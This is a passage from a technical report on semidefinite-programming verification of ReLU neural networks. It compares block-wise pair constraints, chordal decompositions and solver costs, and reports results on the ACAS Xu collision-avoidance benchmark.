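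The same construction applies to any two partitions of a layer that are not nested, because each groups some pair of units that the other separates. For either such pair, we can give the two units the same input and opposite outgoing weights, and give every other unit its own input and an outgoing weight of zero. The partition that groups the pair then gives a bound of 0, while the other gives 1/2. Each partition therefore gives a tighter bound on some network, so we have to look at the weights or run the solver to rank them.

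The blocks also need not form a partition. Each pair inequality holds on its own, so overlapping blocks or any list of pairs would also be valid. Suppose the useful pairs are 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. A partition that covers all three must put the four units in one block, which also adds 1–3, 1–4 and 2–4. A list could include only the three useful pairs, or even only some of the four products for each pair. Khalife and colleagues do not explore this. An advantage of blocks is that the user need not know the useful pairs in advance.

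### What the block misses among its own units

If all the units share one block, the program contains every pair inequality. It can still miss relations that involve more than two units at a time, because the block replaces copositivity with a stricter condition. Here is an inequality for five post-activations, based on a well-known matrix due to the mathematician Alfred Horn:

w_1² + w_2² + w_3² + w_4² + w_5²
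− 2(w_1w_2 + w_2w_3 + w_3w_4 + w_4w_5 + w_5w_1)
+ 2(w_1w_3 + w_2w_4 + w_3w_5 + w_4w_1 + w_5w_2) ≥ 0.

The inequality holds for any five nonnegative numbers, including the outputs of any five ReLU units. Its matrix is copositive but is not the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and an entrywise nonnegative one. The inequality therefore cannot be proved by adding squares and nonnegative multiples of pairwise products, so a relaxed block does not enforce it.

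Such matrices have at least five rows, so this loss can only affect blocks of three or more units, as the previous section noted.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues determine which quadratic constraints on v and w are valid by checking each on–off pattern of the units. For example, if the first of two units is active and the second is inactive, then v = (p, −r) and w = (p, 0), with p and r nonnegative. Substituting these into a quadratic expression in v and w gives a quadratic expression in p and r, which must be nonnegative for all nonnegative p and r. This means that its 2 × 2 matrix must be copositive. A constraint is valid exactly when the corresponding condition holds for every pattern. With n units there are 2ⁿ patterns, so describing the complete set of constraints requires 2ⁿ copositivity conditions, each on an n × n matrix.

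They also prove that only two functions satisfy every constraint in the set: the ReLU, applied to each entry of v, and the flipped ReLU, min(0, v). The flipped ReLU is unavoidable because a quadratic expression does not change when all its variables switch sign, but in verification the separate constraint w ≥ 0 rules it out. The proof needs only the equation w(v − w) = 0 and the products w_iw_j and (w_i − v_i)(w_j − v_j), all of which a relaxed block contains. The extra constraints in the complete set therefore do not describe the function any better, but they help because the program imposes constraints only on averages, and some averages satisfy the weaker set but violate the complete one.

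### The four-unit example

To see whether the complete set makes a practical difference, Vahedi Noori and colleagues applied it to a feedback system with four state variables and four ReLUs, like a small recurrent network. A gain α scales the effect of the ReLUs on the rest of the system. At α = 0 they have no effect and the system is stable, and the authors expected it to become unstable eventually as α grows. They compared the constraints from Q1 and the relaxed Q2, which are the ones a block uses, with the complete set:

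| Constraints | Stability provable up to | Time for 20 values of α between 0 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 and relaxed Q2 | about 0.699 | 17.5 seconds |
| Complete set | about 1.1016 | 22.1 seconds |

The complete set extended the provable range by more than half and took about a quarter more time. It also gave tighter bounds on how strongly the system amplifies a disturbance.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues take the gap as a sign that Q1 and Q2 cover only part of the complete set. The relaxation of Q2 is the more likely cause (own deduction). Suppose Q2 could be any copositive matrix. By the duality that Ebihara and colleagues list, the matrix of averaged products would then have to come from vectors z without negative entries. For each unit, the average of w(w − v) must be zero. Since these products would be nonnegative, each of them would have to be zero, so every one of those vectors would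 describe real ReLU behaviour and satisfy the complete set. (Brown and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that their completely positive program is exact.) The two classes could then differ only in limiting cases, which do not affect a stability test with strict inequalities.

The matrix sizes fit this explanation. For four units, Q2 has eight rows, so relaxing it can lose tightness. The complete set uses 16 conditions on matrices with four rows, and relaxing these loses no tightness.

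A second example in the same paper is closer to verification because it concerns a feedforward network, with three hidden units in two layers. The task is to bound how fast the output can change with the input. Constraints that treat each unit separately gave a bound of 1.2528. The complete set of constraints for this task, which describes differences between two runs of the network, gave 1.1817 and took 3.6 seconds instead of 0.3. The largest rate observed over ten million random pairs of inputs was also 1.1817, so the second bound is tight to the digits shown. The weaker program had no relations between units, so we cannot tell from this example how much of the improvement a relaxed block would have achieved.

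For a block of two units, the complete set adds nothing, since the relaxation of Q2 is already exact there. The bound for the two-unit network with two inputs is still 2.31, above the true maximum of 2, because the complete set includes only constraints on v and w that hold for every possible v. It leaves out products with the input limits, which also depend on the set of inputs under study.

The complete set looks most promising for blocks of three or four units. It would replace the condition on Q2 with 8 or 16 conditions on matrices of three or four rows, and the relaxation would be exact for each. With five or more units, relaxing the complete set can also lose tightness, although Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that the result is always at least as tight as the relaxed Q2. The number of conditions soon becomes the obstacle, since a single block of ten units, the limit that Khalife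 and colleagues used, would need 1,024. Neither group tried the complete set with small blocks on a feedforward network, so it is unknown whether using it on blocks of four units would work better than relating ten units only in pairs.

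## How block size changes the size of the program

A semidefinite program can be large because its main matrix has many rows or because it has many multipliers. The block size affects only the number of multipliers.

The matrix in the main inequality has one row for each input, one for each post-activation and one for the constant 1. With 5 inputs and 300 hidden units it has 306 rows, whether every unit has its own block or all 300 share one, because relating two units changes entries that the matrix already has. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (2025) likewise states that the layer widths determine the number of rows in DeepSDP's constraints, while the number of multipliers grows with the widths if the program treats each unit alone and with their squares if it relates units to one another.

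### Counting multipliers and pairs

For a block of s units, Q1 has s diagonal entries. Q2 is symmetric with 2s rows, so it has s(2s + 1) free entries, and N2 has the same number. Each block therefore has s(4s + 3) variables. If n units divide evenly into n/s blocks, the published form has n(4s + 3) variables and n/s extra semidefinite conditions, each on a matrix with 2s rows.

The reduced form keeps only Q1 and the pair inequalities, which the previous section showed give the same bound. Each block needs s variables for Q1 and four for each of its s(s − 1)/2 pairs. The total over all blocks is n(2s − 1) variables, with no extra semidefinite conditions. Both forms cover n(s − 1)/2 pairs.

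For n = 300, before any pruning, the counts are (own arithmetic):

| Block size s | Extra semidefinite conditions | Variables, published form | Variables, reduced form | Pairs covered | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 with 2 rows | 2,100 | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 150 with 4 rows | 3,300 | 900 | 150 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 60 with 10 rows | 6,900 | 2,700 | 600 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 30 with 20 rows | 12,900 | 5,700 | 1,350 | 3.0% |
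| 50 | 6 with 100 rows | 60,900 | 29,700 | 7,350 | 16.4% |
| 300 | 1 with 600 rows | 360,900 | 179,700 | 44,850 | 100% |

Blocks of ten units, the limit that Khalife and colleagues used, leave out 97% of the pairs. Each additional pair adds eight variables in the published form and four in the reduced form, at every block size.

The table leaves out the variables that the program needs whatever the block size. With five inputs, there are about 1,500 of these: five per unit for the scalar and interval constraints, one per input, and one for the bound b.

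### Why time grows faster than the number of multipliers

Khalife and colleagues use MOSEK, an interior-point solver. It approaches the optimum through a series of trial solutions whose matrices have no zero eigenvalues. At each step it solves a system of m linear equations, where m is the number of multipliers. *How Far Can We Go With Primal–Dual Interior Point Methods for SDP?* explains that standard solvers store and factorise a dense m × m matrix to solve this system, and that memory often limits the size of the problem before running time does.

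Zheng, Fantuzzi and Papachristodoulou (2021), in *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization*, give the cost of one step, up to constant factors. For a main matrix with D rows, the time is

D³m + D²m² + m³,

and the memory is D² + m². They write m for the number of equations in the standard form of a semidefinite program. Each equation in that form has one multiplier, and *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025) derives DeepSDP in this way, as the dual of a relaxation in the product view.

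Zheng and colleagues put the practical limit on an ordinary computer at a few hundred for D and a few thousand for m. A network with 300 hidden units is near the limit for D at any block size. In the published form, blocks of ten already exceed the limit for m.

Doubling s almost doubles m, which makes D²m² almost four times as large and m³ almost eight times. Going from blocks of 10 to blocks of 50 multiplies the number of block variables by 4.7, the memory by about 22, and m³ by about 105. At eight bytes per entry, a dense matrix for 12,900 variables takes 1.3 GB, one for 60,900 takes 30 GB, and one for 360,900 takes about a terabyte (own arithmetic). A user in the forum thread *How to deal with "out of space" error when using Mosek* ran out of memory on a problem that could require a dense matrix with 78,307 rows, or 49 GB.

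Khalife and colleagues tested how m affects time when D stays fixed, although they used tanh units instead of ReLUs. They described each unit with either two or nine quadratic constraints. For networks with 10 inputs and six hidden layers of 64 units, the average time was 14.6 seconds with two constraints and 300.8 seconds with nine, about 21 times as long. This fits the D²m² term well, since the number of activation multipliers rose by a factor of 4.5, which would increase that term by a factor of about 20. In the smallest networks, with two layers of 16 units, the time rose by a factor of only 1.6, probably because fixed overheads took up most of it. Khalife and colleagues attribute the growth in time mainly to the dimension of the matrix, but this comparison shows that adding multipliers can also increase the time greatly when the dimension is fixed.

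If all three terms in the formula have the same constant, adding blocks of ten to the 300-unit network should make each step about 88 times slower (own calculation). On a benchmark with networks of this size, the measured slowdown was about 29 times.

One possible reason for the difference is that N2 requires less computation than its number of entries suggests. According to a post in the forum thread *Possible size of SDP*, whose author was writing from memory, two multipliers need a nonzero entry in the solver's system only if they appear in the same semidefinite condition. The entries of Q1 and Q2 all appear in the main matrix inequality, so they all interact, but each entry of N2 appears only in its own block's condition. A solver can therefore eliminate the N2 entries one block at a time, which leaves a dense system for n(2s + 2) block variables, or 6,600 at s = 10. This lowers the predicted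 slowdown from 88 to 27 (own deduction). The agreement with the measured 29 may be partly luck, since pruning also shrinks these networks and Khalife and colleagues do not report how many units it removed.

The reduced form is therefore less of an improvement than it appears from the table. At s = 10 it has 5,700 variables, only 900 fewer than the 6,600 that remain after eliminating N2. The difference is three variables per unit at any block size.

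### How the cost grows with the network

Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) report in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* that, for n units, the time interior-point methods need grows with n⁶ and the memory with n⁴. The formula above gives these powers when the program relates every pair, because m then grows with n². With a fixed block size, m grows only with n, so the time per step grows with n⁴ and the memory with n² (own deduction). Limiting the block size therefore helps most in large networks, but even a program with no pair relations becomes slow because D still grows. *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (2022) reports that the computation a matrix inequality requires usually grows at least cubically with its size, which is the reason for splitting the main one into smaller ones.

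Dathathri and colleagues avoid the large linear system by using a first-order method that improves the multipliers in small steps. Each step takes a fixed number of forward and backward passes through the network, and memory use grows only linearly with the number of units. On a convolutional network for recognising digits, the method proved robustness for 88% of images, compared with 1% for linear programming.

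Nobody has tried the method with blocks. It accepts any quadratic constraints, so a user could add pair inequalities to it by storing one number for each (own deduction). It is less precise than an interior-point method, but every step gives a valid bound, so the user can stop once the bound is good enough.

### What pruning saves

Pruning reduces both D and m. Deleting a unit that is always inactive removes its row from the main matrix and its multipliers from the program. For a unit that is always active, pruning removes the multipliers, and it also removes the row if the verifier replaces w with the weighted sum that defines v.

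Suppose a network has five inputs and 300 hidden units, of which 100 are always inactive, 80 are always active and 120 are unstable (own example). Eliminating both kinds of stable unit shrinks the main matrix from 306 rows to 126. Blocks of ten then need 5,160 variables instead of 12,900, and the D²m² term becomes about 37 times smaller.

The same blocks also cover 540 of the 7,140 remaining pairs, or 7.6% instead of 3.0%. The user could then choose larger blocks. Five blocks of 24 would cover 19% of the pairs and need 11,880 variables, still fewer than before pruning. A suitable value of s_max therefore depends on the number of unstable units, which can differ between input sets even for the same network.

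### Deep networks can leave the solver no room

A program that fits in memory can still fail because it is numerically difficult. In deeper networks, the constraints tend to allow no matrix of products P whose eigenvalues are all positive. The program then has no strict interior, which Ueda and colleagues call interior-point vanishing, and interior-point solvers become unreliable.

Measuring how far P can stay from having a zero eigenvalue required 512-bit arithmetic, which was practical only with images shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels. On images of digits and clothing, this margin fell by a factor of 12 to 32 for every two layers added, up to eight layers, and had disappeared by ten layers.

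The theory explains only part of this. Ueda and colleagues prove that an always inactive unit eliminates the interior, but their proof applies only when the unit's computed upper bound is exactly zero, and pruning removes those units. They also prove that P has a small eigenvalue if a unit's incoming weights and bias are all small. This can happen at any depth, although a deeper network has more units where it could.

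In exact arithmetic, the interior may often be very thin rather than empty. Averaging the products over real runs of the network gives an allowed P, and its eigenvalues are all positive unless some fixed weighted sum of the inputs, the post-activations and the number 1 is zero for every input (own deduction). A solver with ordinary precision may fail whether the interior is thin or empty.

Blocks can shrink or eliminate the interior but cannot widen it, because each pair inequality only removes matrices from the allowed set. In the earlier example of two units with the same input, the pair inequalities forced w_1 and w_2 to agree in every case. This gives P a zero eigenvalue, which is why the multipliers had to grow without limit as the bound approached 0. Two units with nearly parallel weights and matching biases would leave a very thin interior, so putting the most similar units in one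 block could make the program harder to solve (own deduction). If the match is exact, the verifier can merge the two units and combine their outgoing weights.

### Remedies for a vanishing interior

Ueda and colleagues tried five changes to the 2018 relaxation. They used full-size digit images, networks with 20 units per layer and a solver with ordinary precision. They counted a problem as solved when the values from the product view and the multiplier view differed by less than 10⁻⁶. The success rates were:

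| Change to the program | 8 layers | 10 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Remove the interval constraints on hidden units | 100% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Allow an error of up to 0.01 in the ReLU equation | 100% | 100% | 78% | 24% |
| Rescale the matrix, or rescale the weights | 88% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Relax the ReLU towards a leaky ReLU | 82% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

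Allowing an error in the ReLU equation made the bounds noticeably looser. Removing the interval constraints barely changed them, but this comparison includes only problems that every method solved, which excludes nearly all the deeper networks.

Removing the interval constraints also conflicts with the method of Khalife and colleagues, which includes them in the final program. These constraints can tighten the bound, as the single-unit example in the background section showed. A verifier could still use the intervals for pruning and leave them out of the program, but nobody has tested this with blocks.

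Ueda and colleagues also considered facial reduction, a general technique that rewrites the program in a smaller space where an interior exists. They did not try it because it requires solving further semidefinite programs, which can have numerical problems of their own.

They decided against MOSEK because its tolerances let it accept solutions that slightly violate the equations or the eigenvalue condition. If the main matrix has even a slightly positive eigenvalue, the stated bound does not follow. The user can repair the bound afterwards (own deduction, similar to a step in the method of Dathathri and colleagues). The user first sets any negative multipliers of inequalities to zero, which is enough to make them valid in the reduced form, and then computes the largest eigenvalue of the main matrix, δ. If δ is positive, the output is still at most b + δR/2, where R is an upper bound on the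 sum of squares of the inputs, the post-activations and the number 1.

With 306 entries of size at most 10, R is 30,600, so an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁶ raises the bound by about 0.015. If the entries can reach 100, the same eigenvalue raises it by about 1.5. Tight intervals are therefore useful for the repair even if the program omits them.

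## Blocks and layer boundaries

As long as the main matrix inequality is a single condition, as in the work of Khalife and colleagues, a block that spans two layers makes the program no larger than a block of the same size inside one layer would. The layer boundary matters only if the verifier splits this inequality into smaller ones, which the network's layered structure makes possible.

### Where the main matrix is zero

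Each entry of the main matrix is the coefficient of a product of two values, such as w_1w_2 or x_1w_3. The entry is zero if no constraint contains that product. A unit's pre-activation v depends only on the previous layer, so w(v − w) contains products of w with values in that layer. The interval constraint (v − l)(u − v) contains products of two values in the previous layer. Neither constraint contains products of values two or more layers apart.

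Take a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of two units: units 1 and 2 in the first layer, 3 and 4 in the second, and 5 and 6 in the third. Its main matrix has nine rows, counting the one for the constant 1. With the scalar and interval constraints and a linear output bound, the pattern is as follows, where × marks a group of entries that may be nonzero:

| | Inputs | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Constant |
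|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | × | × | 0 | 0 | × |
| Layer 1 | × | × | × | 0 | × |
| Layer 2 | 0 | × | × | × | × |
| Layer 3 | 0 | 0 | × | × | × |
| Constant | × | × | × | × | × |

Here 24 of the 81 entries are zero, and the share of zeros grows with depth. With five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, 52,500 of the 93,636 entries, or 56%, are zero (own arithmetic).

### Splitting one condition into several

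Whether such a matrix can be split depends on the graph that has a point for each row and a line between two points if the matrix entry for that pair may be nonzero. A clique is a group of points that are all joined to one another, and it is maximal if no other point is joined to all of them. The graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more points has a line between two points that are not neighbours in the cycle.

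Zheng and colleagues state the theorem that makes the split possible. If the graph is chordal, the matrix has no negative eigenvalue exactly when it is a sum of smaller matrices, one for each maximal clique, that also have none. (For verification, we apply this to the negative of the main matrix.) Their smallest example has the rows (2, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 2). The zeros separate the first row from the third, so the cliques are rows 1–2 and rows 2–3. The matrix splits into one part with rows (2, 1) and (1, 0.5) and another with rows (0.5, 1) and (1, 2). Both parts contain the middle entry, so its value of 1 must be divided between them, and here only an equal division leaves both parts without a negative eigenvalue.

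A sum of matrices without negative eigenvalues has none itself, so a proof from the smaller conditions is always valid. If the sparsity pattern is chordal, every matrix with that pattern and no negative eigenvalues can be split into such a sum, with one matrix per clique. For every pattern that is not chordal, some matrix without negative eigenvalues cannot be split this way. Treating some of the zeros as possibly nonzero, until every cycle of four or more nodes has a shortcut, makes the pattern chordal but the cliques larger.

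The pattern in the table is chordal. Its cliques are the inputs with layer 1, layer 1 with layer 2, and layer 2 with layer 3. Each clique also includes the constant. Three conditions on five-row matrices can therefore replace one condition on a nine-row matrix.

In the network with six layers of 50, the largest clique has 101 rows, compared with 306 for the whole matrix. But the solver must also compute how to split the entries where cliques overlap. Each of the five overlaps contains 50 units and the constant, so it has 1,326 entries, for a total of 6,630 extra unknowns (own arithmetic). That is more than the 5,700 variables that blocks of ten need in their reduced form. However, each extra unknown appears in only two of the small conditions, which a solver can exploit.

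A matching theorem for the product view lets the program omit products such as x_1w_5. If the matrix of products for each clique has no negative eigenvalue, and overlapping cliques have the same values for the products they share, then values exist for the missing products that complete the large matrix P without giving it a negative eigenvalue.

### Layer-based programs since 2021

In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts* (2021), Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues added linear cuts to the 2018 relaxation and replaced its single large matrix of products with one matrix for each pair of successive layers. They proved that splitting the matrix doesn't change the optimum. They also tried a faster version in which neighbouring matrices have to agree only on the values of the units they share, not on the products of those values. For a shared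 layer of 100 units, this reduces the number of equations from 5,150 to 100 (own arithmetic).

They tested both versions on the first 100 test images of handwritten digits, leaving out those that the network misclassified. The times are seconds per image, and the percentages are the share of images proved robust:

| Network (layers × units) | 2018 relaxation | Layer pairs | Faster version | Linear programming |
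|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 100 | 2,456 s | 545 s, 75% | 31 s, 24% | 21% |
| 9 × 100 | 2,386 s | 470 s, 35% | 39 s, 18% | 18% |
| 6 × 200 | 16,030 s | 2,133 s, 92% | 89 s, 33% | 30% |
| 9 × 200 | 19,698 s | 1,874 s, 42% | 131 s, 27% | 27% |

Verification with layer pairs was 4.5 to 10.5 times as fast as with the 2018 relaxation. Part of this speedup comes from deleting inactive units, which Batten and colleagues did with the layer pairs but not in their version of the 2018 relaxation. They timed the 2018 relaxation on only three images per network.

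The faster version keeps every ReLU constraint and drops only the requirement that neighbouring matrices agree on products within shared layers, but it proves hardly more than linear programming. Products of units in the same layer therefore carry much of the information from one pair of layers to the next. Batten and colleagues did not include pair inequalities, so only the eigenvalue conditions in their program relate different units. A block inside one layer would constrain exactly the products that neighbouring matrices share, and its effect could reach other layers through them (own deduction).

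### Chordal-DeepSDP and the pair constraints it omits

*Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (2022) does the same for DeepSDP, in the multiplier view. Its program, Chordal-DeepSDP, also allows quadratic claims about the input and output together, such as a bound on the ratio of their lengths. Such a claim fills the corner of the table where the inputs meet the last hidden layer. The inputs and the three hidden layers then form a cycle of four without a shortcut. The paper restores chordality by adding the last hidden layer to every clique, which gives the example two cliques of seven rows each.

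The paper proves that Chordal-DeepSDP is equivalent to DeepSDP, meaning that any multipliers that work in one also work in the other. However, the theorem uses a version of DeepSDP without constraints on pairs of units. Fazlyab and colleagues had allowed these constraints between any two distinct units, including units many layers apart, which would fill in the zeros. A footnote in the 2022 paper justifies omitting them by citing a counterexample to their validity, but that counterexample comes from work on Lipschitz bounds, which compare two runs of a network. For a single run, the pair constraint is valid, as the background section showed. The theorem therefore does not show that the original DeepSDP, with its pair constraints, can be split without loss.

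A second theorem in the paper is more useful for blocks. It shows that adding any valid quadratic constraints on the pre-activations and post-activations of one layer leaves the pattern of zeros unchanged. A block inside one layer adds a constraint of this form. The theorem therefore covers every way of dividing units within layers, whether by order or by similarity (own deduction). The paper did not test any pair constraints.

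Chordal-DeepSDP-2 splits the cliques again to remove the last hidden layer from most of them. The paper proves that a solution to this program also solves Chordal-DeepSDP, but only conjectures the converse. If the claim is a linear output bound, the corner of the table stays zero and the converse follows from the theorem stated by Zheng and colleagues, so the second split loses nothing (own deduction). This assumes that the last clique stays whole. As printed, the construction splits it too, which would remove the link between the last two hidden layers.

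The experiments used networks that predict the motion of a cart with a pole balanced on it. Chaining copies of a network gives predictions several steps ahead and produces a very deep network. DeepSDP sometimes ran out of memory with three copies of a network with four hidden layers of 40 units, although the main matrix had only 484 rows and the machine had 692 GB of memory. On a smaller network, both chordal versions were much faster than DeepSDP, with no observed loss of accuracy. Depth made little difference to one reported bound, which limits the ratio of output length to input length. With interval constraints alone, this bound was 2.616 for one step and 2.795 for five, and further constraints tightened it.

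DeepSDP often ran more than ten times faster when a software package rewrote it in its dual form before passing it to the solver. It then beat Chordal-DeepSDP in nearly every test on the larger network, and Chordal-DeepSDP-2 on the shallower networks. The paper suggests that the dual form may suit the solver's internal heuristics. A simpler explanation (own deduction) is that the original form creates one equation for each distinct entry of the main matrix. With 484 rows, that would mean about 117,000 equations and a dense system of 110 GB before any working copies. Some of the measured advantage of chordal decomposition may therefore come from an inefficient baseline. In very deep networks, chordal decomposition kept its advantage even against the faster form. It helps less in wide networks, because a clique always contains two whole layers.

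### The 2026 method and the effect of pruning

More recent work still uses pairs of layers. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, published in July, address the fact that earlier methods solve one program for every wrong class an attacker might aim for. Their program covers all the classes at once, with extra variables that select the most dangerous one. Because they solve it only once, they can afford more constraints that multiply two valid linear inequalities, which is also how the pair inequalities arise. They compared it with the method of Batten and colleagues, with and without 10% of these product constraints. The times are per image and cover all classes:

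| Network | Layer pairs | Layer pairs with 10% of products | One program for all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 100, 10 classes | 41 of 96, 559 s | 41 of 96, 3,699 s | 25 of 96, 5,896 s |
| 9 × 200, 10 classes | 56 of 100, 906 s | 56 of 100, 12,184 s | 71 of 100, 5,054 s |
| 100 classes | 72,136 s (one image) | 92,776 s (one image) | 121 of 139, 2,091 s |

The new method is far faster with 100 classes. With ten classes, it is slower than plain layer pairs, and it proves fewer images robust on one network and more on the other. The middle column is more relevant to blocks. Adding 10% of the products left the decomposition intact but still made the program about 7 times slower on the first network and 13 times slower on the second, and it proved no more images robust. Boyer and colleagues write that these constraints improve the certification rate, but their table shows no improvement at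 this percentage. The table does not report the bounds, which may have tightened without crossing zero.

Boyer and colleagues also found that pruning can destroy the pattern of zeros. Deleting an inactive unit is harmless, but an active unit in layer 2 equals a weighted sum of values in layer 1. If the verifier substitutes this sum into the pre-activations of layer 3, the ReLU constraints there multiply values from layers 1 and 3. A single active unit with nonzero outgoing weights is enough to couple these two layers completely and merge all three layers into one clique (own deduction). To avoid this, Boyer and colleagues replace each product of distant values with linear upper and lower bounds, which loosens the relaxation somewhat. On the 9 × 100 network, removing active units cut the time of their new method by more than 60% when active units outnumbered unstable ones by at least 1.5 to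 1. The loss in the bound shrank as the share of active units grew.

A verifier can instead keep each active unit's row and impose w = v as an equation. This preserves the zeros but reduces size less than pruning does.

### Which pair inequalities keep the pattern

The following derivation is this report's own. The pre-activations of two units in layer k depend only on layer k − 1, so all four of the units' pair inequalities contain only products of values in these two layers. The main matrix already has entries for these products.

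Units 4 and 5 in the example network form a pair that crosses a layer boundary. Unit 4 is in layer 2, so v_4 depends on w_1 and w_2. Unit 5 is in layer 3, so v_5 depends on w_3 and w_4.

| Pair inequality | Products of values two layers apart |
|---|---|
| w_4w_5 ≥ 0 | none |
| w_4(w_5 − v_5) ≥ 0 | none |
| (w_4 − v_4)w_5 ≥ 0 | w_1w_5 and w_2w_5 |
| (w_4 − v_4)(w_5 − v_5) ≥ 0 | w_1w_5 and w_2w_5 |

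Only the last two fill in zeros, because both multiply w_5 by the pre-activation of the earlier unit. DeepSDP's constraint on this pair does the same. If units 4 and 5 form a block, the clique of layers 1 and 2 must include unit 5, so it grows from five rows to six. Unit 6 stays outside that clique, and the clique of layers 2 and 3 does not change.

In larger layers, too, a block that crosses from layer k to layer k + 1 adds only its own units from layer k + 1 to the clique of layers k − 1 and k (for k = 1, layer k − 1 is the input), and the pattern remains chordal. With layers of 50 units and blocks of ten, at most nine units join, so the clique grows from 101 rows to no more than 110. The clique grows much more if many blocks cross the same boundary. If every unit in layer k + 1 shares a block with a unit in layer k, the clique has to contain three whole layers, or 151 rows. Blocks that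 join distant layers are worse still, since they create long cycles that need further shortcuts to make the pattern chordal.

### How often sequential blocks cross

A layer boundary is a single point in the sequential list, so at most one block can cross it. If every layer has at least as many unstable units as the block size limit, no block crosses two boundaries. With layers of 50 units and blocks of ten, a block ends at each boundary, so none crosses until pruning removes units and shifts the later ones in the list.

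Suppose a network has five inputs, and pruning leaves 37, 42 and 28 unstable units in its three layers, with all the deleted units inactive (an example made up for this report). The fourth block then contains seven units from the first layer and three from the second, and the eighth contains nine from the second and one from the third. The clique of the inputs and layer 1 grows from 43 rows to 46, and that of layers 1 and 2 grows from 80 to 81. The clique of layers 2 and 3 stays at 71 rows.

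Sequential grouping covers 471 pairs here, 30 of them between layers. Starting a new block at every layer boundary covers 455. There are few extra pairs or rows, so the choice has little effect on program size for ordinary sequential blocks. The choice could still affect the bound if one of the 30 between-layer pairs matters.

### The case for crossing a boundary

Two units in different layers can compute the same function of the input. In this example (own example), the input x ranges from −1 to 1. The first layer has two units, which compute w_1 = max(0, x) and x + 1, which is never negative. In the second layer, an active unit passes w_1 on unchanged, and the other unit subtracts 1 from x + 1 and applies the ReLU, giving w_2 = max(0, x). The network outputs w_1 − w_2, which is always 0.

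Each layer has only one unstable unit, so a grouping that stays within layers cannot put the two in the same block. Once the verifier replaces the active units with the sums they compute, the program is the same as the one in an earlier section for two units with the same input. Its bound is 1/2 without a block containing both units and 0 with one. Grouping by cosine similarity would not pair these units, because it compares only units in the same layer.

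Keeping only the two cross-layer inequalities that preserve the zeros does not help in this example. Under the scalar constraints and without interval bounds, the average of the cases x = 1, w_1 = w_2 = 1 and x = −1, w_1 = 0, w_2 = −1 satisfies both inequalities and still gives an output of 1/2. The inequality that excludes this average is w_2(w_1 − v_1) ≥ 0, one of the two that couple distant layers.

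Letting blocks cross layer boundaries also fills them more evenly, which matters most when pruning leaves only a few unstable units in each layer. With six layers of three unstable units, blocks that stay within layers cover 18 pairs of units however high the size limit is, while sequential blocks of up to ten units cover 73 (own arithmetic). But with so few units the whole matrix is small, and there is little reason to decompose it.

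### The case for staying within layers

The case for keeping each block within one layer is strongest for deep networks with many unstable units per layer, where a solver may be unable to handle the main matrix as a single condition. Such blocks leave every clique at its original size, and by the theorem on single-layer constraints, splitting the matrix does not loosen the bound. The user can also form blocks within a layer by similarity or any other rule without checking its effect on the cliques. A rule that could group units from any layers might fill most of the matrix's zeros.

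No published experiment compares blocks kept within layers to blocks that cross layer boundaries for the same network and block size. Khalife and colleagues do not split the main matrix, so their program would gain no speed from keeping blocks within layers. A user who splits it can start with blocks inside layers and add a few pairs across a boundary if the bound is too loose. Each unit from the later layer in those pairs adds one row to one clique.

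## The collision-avoidance benchmark

Khalife and colleagues tested their blocks on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose 45 neural networks are a standard benchmark for verification. They ran the same program with and without blocks, so their results show how much the blocks tighten the bounds and how much solver time they add.

### The networks and property 1

Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft. It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units each and five outputs, one score for each piece of advice the system can give. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) lists the advice as clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

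The benchmark has ten properties. Property 1 covers encounters in which the other aircraft is far away and much slower, so "clear of conflict" should not get a high score. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) explains that the inputs range over a box and that the property is an upper bound on the first output. The bound is 1500.

Khalife and colleagues used this input box but went further than the property requires. They bounded each of the five outputs from above and below and recorded the width of the resulting interval. This takes ten semidefinite programs per network, or 450 for all 45 (own arithmetic). They compared three versions of the program:

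- the exact scalar constraints, with hidden-unit intervals from interval bound propagation
- the same, plus blocks with s_max = 10
- the same blocks, with tighter hidden-unit intervals from polytope propagation, a layer-by-layer method described below

They also ran three existing tools. NNV encloses each layer's values in shapes called star sets, and CORA uses zonotopes, which are polytopes symmetric about their centre. α-CROWN bounds each ReLU between straight lines and adjusts their slopes to tighten the result. Each tool bounded the outputs over the whole input box in a single pass.

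The average widths were:

| Method | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar constraints | 182.2 | 150.0 | 156.3 | 179.5 | 172.2 | 8.3 s per bound |
| With blocks | 128.2 | 107.9 | 110.9 | 126.4 | 120.5 | 239 s per bound |
| With blocks and propagation | 93.1 | 75.5 | 77.4 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 258 s per bound, plus propagation |
| NNV | 332.0 | 255.9 | 268.4 | 308.2 | 305.5 | 5.9 s per network |
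| α-CROWN | 373.3 | 288.4 | 302.5 | 347.2 | 344.1 | 3.1 s per network |
| CORA | 5241.5 | 4454.8 | 4657.4 | 4963.8 | 4799.3 | 0.16 s per network |

The paper does not give the unit of the widths, so we cannot compare them with the limit of 1500. The ratios between methods do not depend on the unit.

### About 30% less width for 29 times the solver time

Grouping the ReLU units into blocks narrowed the average interval by 28% to 30% on every output, but each bound took about 29 times as long to compute. The total solver time for all 450 bounds rose from about one hour to about 30 hours (own calculations).

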